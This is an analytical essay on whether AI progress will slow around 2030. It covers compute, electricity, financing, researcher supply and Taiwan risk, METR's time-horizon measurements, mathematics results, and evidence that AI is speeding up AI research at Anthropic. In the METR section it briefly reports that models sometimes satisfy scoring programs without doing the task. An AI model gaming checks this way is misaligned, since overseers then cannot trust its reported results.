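The first row is clearly too fast, since nobody's compute grew tenfold in a year. The third is close to Sevilla and Edelman's forecast, made on other grounds, that the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10^29 calculations, a thousand times as many as the largest runs in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that chip supply would allow a run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 calculations, so their forecast is at the low end of that range.

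The rule implies a much gentler slowdown than Todd expects. Under the rule, compute growth would not fall to 1.6x a year until the late 2030s, while Todd expects about 1.5x as early as 2029. Between 2031 and 2035, compute would grow tenfold under the rule and about fivefold at Todd's rate. Sevilla and Edelman think that after 2030 either automation will raise economic growth enough to pay for further expansion, or expansion will slow radically.

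### Electricity

80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if they kept selling at their current rate, and that a further tenfold expansion by 2030 would take 40% or more. Other estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to the 8.4% implied by a report from RAND, a research institute.

The 40% figure is probably too high for a tenfold increase in computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Each year, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its computing power quadrupled. At that ratio, ten times the computing power needs about six times the electricity, so AI would use roughly 25% of the US supply.

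Raising AI's share of US electricity supply from 4% to 25% by 2030 would be very hard. It would take nearly 300 gigawatts of new generating capacity. The United States expects to add almost 160 gigawatts between 2024 and 2028, or about 40 a year. At that pace, construction would take more than seven years, even if all the new capacity went to AI. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant would take two to three years to build, and the largest US plants have taken two to six. Local opposition and a shortage of skilled workers could slow the work further.

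Developers can afford to pay more for power. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over five years, the building and equipment cost $7.6 billion a year, so tripling every running cost would raise the yearly total by only about a fifth, from $8.5 billion to $10.3 billion. Leaving a finished data centre idle for a year while it waits for a grid connection would waste far more. It therefore makes sense for companies to pay two or three times the normal price for power that is available sooner, even from less efficient generators. Dylan Patel expects paying more to solve the problem, because many kinds of generating equipment are on sale. The supply of electricity may determine where companies build and may delay individual sites, but it is less likely than the supply of chips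 to hold back AI as a whole.

### Money

Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for the models of 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, more than the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project and comparable to building the railways.

Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. So far the leading developers have grown faster than this total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer increase their share, quadrupling their compute each year would require world investment to more than double each year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic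 growth dramatically.

Revenue has grown fast enough to make investors take the possibility seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had grown about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025. Such projections can mislead, but actual revenue was also rising quickly. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported more revenue in those three months than Anthropic would have made in a full year at its end-of-2025 rate of $9 billion.

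Whether the next hundredfold expansion is affordable depends on how long this revenue growth lasts. Todd's extrapolation has revenue tripling each year and reaching $10 trillion around 2030. If the two companies' revenue only doubled each year from August 2026, it would reach $1.7 trillion in August 2030, enough to support investment on a similar scale. If it grew 50% a year, which is still very fast for companies of their size, it would reach about $530 billion, and a multi-trillion-dollar programme would be hard to justify.

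Companies have to borrow until the revenue arrives. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by five of the largest cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Companies that profit from the construction guarantee most of the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion, most of which investors lent at 5.75% interest. They also lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5%.

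Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing costs of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a possible total of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Both views can be right, because developers can evidently finance the projects they are building now, but nobody has shown that they can finance projects many times larger.

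### How a funding crash could cause a stall

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the lack of growth to the weak reception of the company's newest model. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the third quarter, more than three months of revenue at its current rate, and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

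Two flat months at one company don't yet show that investors are abandoning AI, and in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation ever. But You and Bye had already noticed a possible slowdown in the growth of the two companies' combined revenue, which nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

Slower revenue growth can cut investment sharply, because companies buy chips to serve the sales they expect. A developer that earns $100 billion a year and expects to earn $300 billion next year needs new capacity for $200 billion of extra sales. If it lowers its forecast to $150 billion, it needs new capacity for only $50 billion, a quarter as much, even though it still expects revenue to grow by half.

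The cut then leads to further cuts. With less new compute, developers train smaller successors, which improve less and give customers less reason to spend more. Free models catch up with the paid ones and push prices down. Lenders then charge more or refuse to lend. The guarantees that make borrowing cheap today could make matters worse, since Broadcom would have to cover missed payments just as its own chip sales fell. Progress could stall this way even if more compute would still have improved the models as reliably as before.

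By a rough calculation, flat spending would bring about Todd's slowdown within three years, and a crash would do so immediately, even with no shortage of chips. Assume that new supply has been growing 2.5x a year, that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, and that no chips wear out. If spending then stopped rising but did not fall, the stock of compute would still grow about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. If spending halved and stayed there, growth would drop to about 1.4x at once.

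Some revenue would keep growing through a crash, because many businesses have yet to adopt existing models. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. This growth would help the companies survive, but it would do less to protect their research budgets, which depend on investors expecting much better models.

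### Researchers

OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period. The number of machine learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years. These figures only approximate the growth of the research workforce, since the staff numbers include people who sell products and the paper counts include work that contributes little to the most capable models.

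New ideas get harder to find, so the workforce has to keep growing to keep up the pace of progress. Suppose each threefold gain in efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before. A team of fixed size that achieves the first in a year will need a year and a half for the second and almost three and a half years for the fourth. To achieve one every year, the team has to grow by half every year. Chip designers face the same problem, so even the 30% yearly improvement in Todd's arithmetic depends on a growing number of engineers.

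Growth like this can continue for a while because AI companies still employ few people. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other large technology company, so both can afford to hire many more. But if OpenAI's staff kept growing tenfold every four years, it would need almost a million employees by 2035. It would run out of people with the necessary talent and training long before that.

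Todd expects the research workforce to grow easily until the end of the decade and more slowly in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. This is the least certain of his dates, because nobody knows how many people are advancing the technology, or how much less the next hundred thousand would contribute than the first few thousand. Higher pay could attract more physicists and mathematicians, but a shortage of compute would limit what they could achieve.

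### Taiwan and other shocks

All these estimates assume that nothing interrupts the supply of chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, and its main site for the 3-nanometre process is a complex in southern Taiwan. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of China invading Taiwan before 2030 at 25%.

An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of new AI chips. Developers could still train models on the chips they had, and could divert some from serving customers to research. Todd thinks an all-out effort to expand production in the United States, where TSMC already has a plant in Arizona, could restore supply within a couple of years. That looks optimistic for anything close to the present volume, since Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years and building a new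 one takes at least twice as long. After two years without new chips, the world would have less than a sixth of the computing power it would have had at 2.5x annual growth. A war could also prompt governments to spend far more on AI to gain a military advantage, which would speed up the recovery.

A deep recession or another pandemic would do less damage to factories, but could still cut investment and delay the largest training runs by several years. A severe regulatory crackdown driven by public opposition could do the same, though Todd doubts it would stop progress permanently, because the military and economic advantages of resuming would be so large.

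## What measurements of AI capability show

A shortage of chips or money would matter less if AI were already close to doing its own research. The forecasts therefore depend partly on what models can do now and how fast they are improving. Most forecasters start from METR's time horizon. Results in mathematics are a second kind of evidence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts.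 Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff review suspicious passes, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

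P is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit produces two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. The second, s, sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/s), so it is far below the 50% horizon for a model whose success rate falls gradually.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. That makes s about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours. These percentages are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

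The people METR hires have not worked on the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR also tries to use only tasks that are hard to split into independent parts, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task.

### How fast time horizons are growing

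METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table compares those results with the latest estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

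| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 onwards | Original | 165 days | 4.6x |
| 2023 onwards | Enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 onwards | Original | 109 days | 10x |
| 2024 onwards | Enlarged set | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 estimate | New, harder tasks added | about 110 days (3.6 months) | 10x |

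Growth in AI time horizons clearly sped up around 2024, but it is less clear that it is still speeding up. People often summarise the trend as a doubling time that fell from seven months to four and then to 3.6, but this omits METR's January estimate of 89 days, or slightly under three months, for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is slower than that and almost the same as the estimate from the original tasks. A cautious reading is that time horizons have grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024.

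The choice of tasks explains part of the spread. On the enlarged set, the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. This made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper, even though the models were the same.

The latest time horizon, up to 27 hours for the best public models, is hard to compare with earlier ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on the enlarged set of tasks. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, slower than the trend before 2024. But METR changed the tasks in between, and the February estimate was so uncertain that the true value could have been as low as 5.3 hours, which would put the doubling time under four months. Scores from different sets of tasks are therefore a poor basis for judging the trend.

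The trend so far also can't show whether a plateau is coming. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks just like an exponential until it starts to bend. METR does not fit one, because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

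### How far to trust the numbers

Time horizons are least certain for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for them. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still found the model's results impressive. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

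Reasonable changes to the analysis can move the estimate by several hours. METR (2026) tested some of these changes on its estimate for Opus 4.6 in a review of its own modelling assumptions. The estimate fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR used only tasks it had never published. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the estimate by around 30%, though METR could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

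When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The fitted curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR found that most reasonable alternatives to this curve gave results within its published interval, and that the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve.

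Errors like these affect the trend much less. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's time horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real trend would be faster than the measured one.

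In practice, reliability is a more important limit than measurement error. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, and by September the best models had reached about three hours. Even 80% is low for work in which mistakes are expensive or hard to notice. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately. GPT-5's fitted curve implies a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but the curve is unreliable that far from its middle.

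A tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons equals about a year of progress at the current pace, or 3.3 doublings of 3.6 months each. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. If that continues, models' success rate on tasks they complete half the time today will rise to 80% in about a year.

METR's mostly software-related tasks also cover only a small part of the work people do, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential growth in time horizons for other activities, including self-driving and general computer use, but very different absolute levels. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its November report included some tasks that require judgement, and models still did worse than people on these, according to Newsroom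 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Data from inside AI companies suggest how much longer models' time horizons can be on METR's tasks than on real work. Naam compared horizons on employees' real research tasks with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the companies' own horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. These multiples exaggerate the gap because Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from models' scores on a different index. On METR's own tasks, the best models had reached three hours by September, about 11 times OpenAI's horizon and 20 times Google's. Even these smaller gaps make a time horizon on METR's tasks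 a poor guide to how much of an employee's job a model can do.

### Why usefulness can jump

Because errors compound, steady progress in reliability can produce sudden changes in usefulness. The table extends the earlier 20-step calculation to longer tasks.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | almost never | 7 steps |
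| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the 50% horizon about ten times longer. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference to a 20-step task, but a 500-step task goes from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. Many software engineers described a change like this in early 2026, when coding agents they had recently found disappointing became extremely useful.

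Agents can also become more reliable by correcting their own mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it fixes four out of five of its errors, it gets 99% of steps right and completes 82% of the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

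METR's data are evidence against the calculation's assumption that every step is equally risky. If every step were, the 80% horizon would always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. It was 18% for GPT-5 and about 10% for Opus 4.6, though the Opus figure rose to a little over 20% after METR removed the failures on very easy tasks. The likely reason is that only some tasks contain a step the model can hardly ever do. An agent that has failed a task several times may therefore keep failing it.

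Length may also become a worse measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. Cotra argues that few tasks are inherently a year long. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one small error, but they can work in parallel on the smaller pieces that make up any year-long software project. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and assign pieces of a much larger project to the others. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects, in which case AI would complete work-year projects well before its measured time horizon reached 2,000 hours.

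### Was the acceleration a one-time gain?

Time horizons began to grow faster during the one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, so some forecasters argued that much of the acceleration could not last. Suppose reinforcement learning took up 1% of a company's training compute at first and 50% two years later, while the total tripled every year. The compute for reinforcement learning would have grown 450x in two years, or about 21x a year. Once its share stopped rising, that compute could grow only as fast as the total, 3x a year.

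In early 2026, some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen during the year and return to seven months in 2027, but they expected the earlier gains to remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate.

Toby Ord has suggested instead that recent gains came mainly from letting models reason for longer before answering, which uses more inference compute. Such gains would also be hard to sustain. A company pays to train a model once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, so customers will pay for another hundredfold increase in inference compute only on their most valuable problems.

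Early evidence did not show a large effect from reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought companies might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 if they greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, but that much larger training runs had not produced a very large jump.

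By October 2026, more than half of training compute was going to reinforcement learning, so that share could no longer double. If the one-time gain from raising it had been the main cause of the faster progress, a slowdown should have been starting. Kinniment and colleagues found no sign of one, and time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months.

However, a doubling time fitted to several years of models is slow to reflect a change. If time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, and then every seven months from January 2026, a single trend line fitted to the whole period up to November would still show a doubling time of about four months. The November estimate therefore makes a sharp slowdown in 2026 less likely but cannot rule it out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence against a slowdown,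 because it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The sceptics may still have been right that reinforcement learning gave only a one-time gain. Other sources of progress could have replaced it, such as larger pretraining runs, longer reasoning and AI's help with research, just as reinforcement learning made up for slower growth in pretraining in 2024. The next year should provide a better test, because if nothing has replaced that gain, capability should rise noticeably more slowly across models released in 2027 than across those released in 2025, provided METR measures them all on the same tasks.

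### What the results in mathematics add

The most striking results of 2026 have been in mathematics. Epoch AI created FrontierMath after models had mastered the existing mathematics tests. The easiest of its original problems resemble those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and the hardest would normally need an expert in the relevant branch of mathematics. Epoch AI later added a harder level, Tier 4. In September 2026, a little over a year after Tier 4's release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated it, scoring so high that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

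Epoch AI has since switched to a collection of 50 unsolved research problems, chosen because a program can check any proposed solution. By September, AI had solved six. That month, OpenAI's best internal model solved more than 100 open problems. In October, AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, including many that had been open for decades.

These results show that models can do more than repeat solutions they saw in training, since nobody had written down a solution to these problems. They also show that AI can make progress on a single question by reasoning about it at enormous length, as it did with one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million award.

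Solutions to long-unsolved problems are much weaker evidence of reliability than of capability. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard every failed attempt. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a probleach time it tries, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. On average, about five of those answers would be correct and 495 wrong, and if nobody could check them, nobody would know which to use. AI can therefore solve problems that defeated experts for decades while its 80% time horizon on software tasks is only about three hours.

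The number of problems solved is also hard to interpret without knowing how many the systems attempted. Epoch AI's collection is more informative because it has a fixed total. Systems had solved six of its 50 problems, or 12%, though later results may already have raised that figure. AI systems could therefore solve a hundred open problems and still fail at most of those they attempt.

AI is most likely to have similar success in other work that people can do on a computer and check easily. 80,000 Hours expects AI to solve open problems in theoretical physics, computer science, and chemical and biological modelling within the next year or two. Some AI research, such as making training code run faster, also fits this description, but choosing which research questions to pursue does not. Skills can carry over to other kinds of work to some extent. For example, OpenAI's o1 became better at legal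 reasoning, although the company does not seem to have trained it specifically for that.

The mathematical results do little to settle which of Todd's scenarios is right, because AI becomes extremely good at clearly defined problems in both the fast and the long scenario. But they are evidence against one explanation for a future stall, that language models would reach a limit in reasoning long before they matched the best human experts.

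## Whether AI that does AI research removes the limits

AI could ease the shortages of chips and researchers that Todd expects around 2030, by doing research itself and finding algorithms that get more work out of existing chips. Whether this would prevent a slowdown depends on how much of the research AI can take over and how much each improvement speeds up the next.

### How the feedback loop works

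The research feedback loop has four steps:

1. A company hands part of its research to its own models, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
2. It finds better algorithms sooner than its staff would have found them alone.
3. It uses them to build a model that is more capable, cheaper to run, or both. The same chips can now do more research, because they can run more copies of the model or a better one.
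4. It hands over more of the research, including work the previous model could not do, and the cycle repeats.

People slow AI research down as long as they do part of it. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. Better AI could not raise that figure until it took over some of the remaining 10%.

### The condition for acceleration without more chips

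The main model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves this loop out. In an appendix, they add labour to their equation for algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

As before, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is experimental compute. L is research labour, which in the appendix means human researchers. Suppose instead that AI supplies all of it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. If E stays fixed, the equation becomes:

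dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+αλ)

The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ−β). With the number of chips fixed, each improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate if αλ is greater than β and lowers it if αλ is smaller.

Alpha (α) measures how much research depends on labour relative to compute. At 0.5, doubling the labour helps as much as doubling the compute for experiments. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra effort speeds up research. At 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. At lower values, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) is still the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

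Small differences between αλ and β have large effects. Suppose the first tenfold improvement takes a year. If αλ exceeds β by 0.1, the second takes about nine and a half months and the tenth takes six weeks. If αλ falls short of β by 0.1, the second takes 15 months and the tenth takes almost eight years.

Nobody can measure the three numbers directly. Companies have expanded staff and compute at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Experience with human teams may also be a poor guide to λ for AI, since thousands of copies of one model might all have the same ideas, or might coordinate much better than people do.

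Past growth gives a rough check. The table assumes that experimental compute tripled each year, research staff grew 1.6-fold, and algorithms improved at a steady rate. The equation then gives the ratio αλ/β for any given α, and the loop accelerates if that ratio is above 1.

| Past improvement in algorithms | α = 0.3 | α = 0.55 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 3.5x a year | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
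| 10x a year | 0.76 | 1.68 | 2.45 |

METR's Thomas Kwa attributes the value of 0.55 to Ryan Greenblatt. Combined with the estimate of 3.5x a year for past algorithmic progress, it puts the ratio just below the threshold. But the 3.5x estimate is so uncertain that the historical data are compatible with a ratio above or below the threshold.

The loop would still be useful with a ratio below 1, because compute will probably keep growing, only more slowly. If algorithms have improved 2x a year, α is 0.55, AI does all the research and compute of every kind grows 1.5x a year, algorithmic improvement would eventually settle at about 2.1x a year, slightly faster than before. Even a loop that fades on a fixed stock of chips could therefore make up for much of the slowdown, though it could not produce a runaway acceleration.

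### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered both public and unreleased models.

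In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

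| METR's estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

The central figure for Anthropic means the company made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The difference is large enough that outsiders have reason to treat the 2x figure as uncertain.

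METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon do so. On METR's account, then, people are doing research faster with AI's help, but human researchers still set much of the pace.

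Anthropic's view was close to METR's, at least in private. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

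A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already passed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

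### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined METR's two main figures to estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That figure comes from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling in speed on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). If the true acceleration were 1.3x or 3x rather than 2x, the same calculation would give about 1.2x or 2.4x.

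The figure was far higher than forecasters had expected. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The forecasts may have been too cautious, or the measurement may be too high, which METR's range allows for.

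In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half once this extra compute is counted separately.

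The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company doubles both, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44% for AI's contribution to labour. On its own, that contribution would have sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.44, or about 1.36x, instead of 1.74x.

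METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not answer this point, because compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, which weakens the argument. The argument also depends on how quickly Anthropic could move chips from other uses, such as serving customers, and at what cost.

Both attributions could be correct in one sense. Anthropic may have given its researchers more chips because of AI, which would make AI the cause of the whole gain. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what happens when chips run short, because a company cannot keep matching each rise in AI labour with the same rise in compute.

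### What the AI Futures Project's extrapolations give

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Some extended a trend linearly or exponentially, and one used the group's full simulation.

| Method | What it assumes | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing what to try keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
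| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report from using AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research by a growing amount | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can drive a runaway acceleration | During 2027 |
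| Filtered simulation | Only simulated histories that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if AI began to speed up AI research more than it does now. The simulation includes this further speed-up, which is one reason its date is so early. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be 1.2x, the date moved later, because this excluded the other simulated histories, in which faster growth was common.

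The six methods support the group's view that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but they amount to only one or two independent reasons for it. Several depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic's staff, so an error in either would shift more than one row of the table. Davidson's model assumes that αλ is greater than β, which is the point in dispute. The filtered simulation relies on histories to which the model gave a very low probability until November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled why the model was wrong.

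### Why faster staff is not the same as faster progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Producing eight times as much code does not make a company's progress eight times as fast. In a July note, Kwa worked out what the increase in code implied for research. The conclusions were his own, and others at METR disagreed with them.

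The simplest version of the calculation is:

U = M^s

In the formula U = M^s, U is the factor by which a researcher's total output grows, M is the factor by which their code output grows, and s is the share of working time they spent coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, producing eight times as much code would multiply their total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

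The estimated rise in output depends little on how well coding can substitute for researchers' other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will spend the time they save on that other work. To produce eight times as much code in the little time they still spend coding, they must be coding at least 20 times as fast, and the time saved raises their output about 2.75x. If coding substitutes very well, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so they need to be only about four times as fast to produce that much code, and their output rises about 3.1x.

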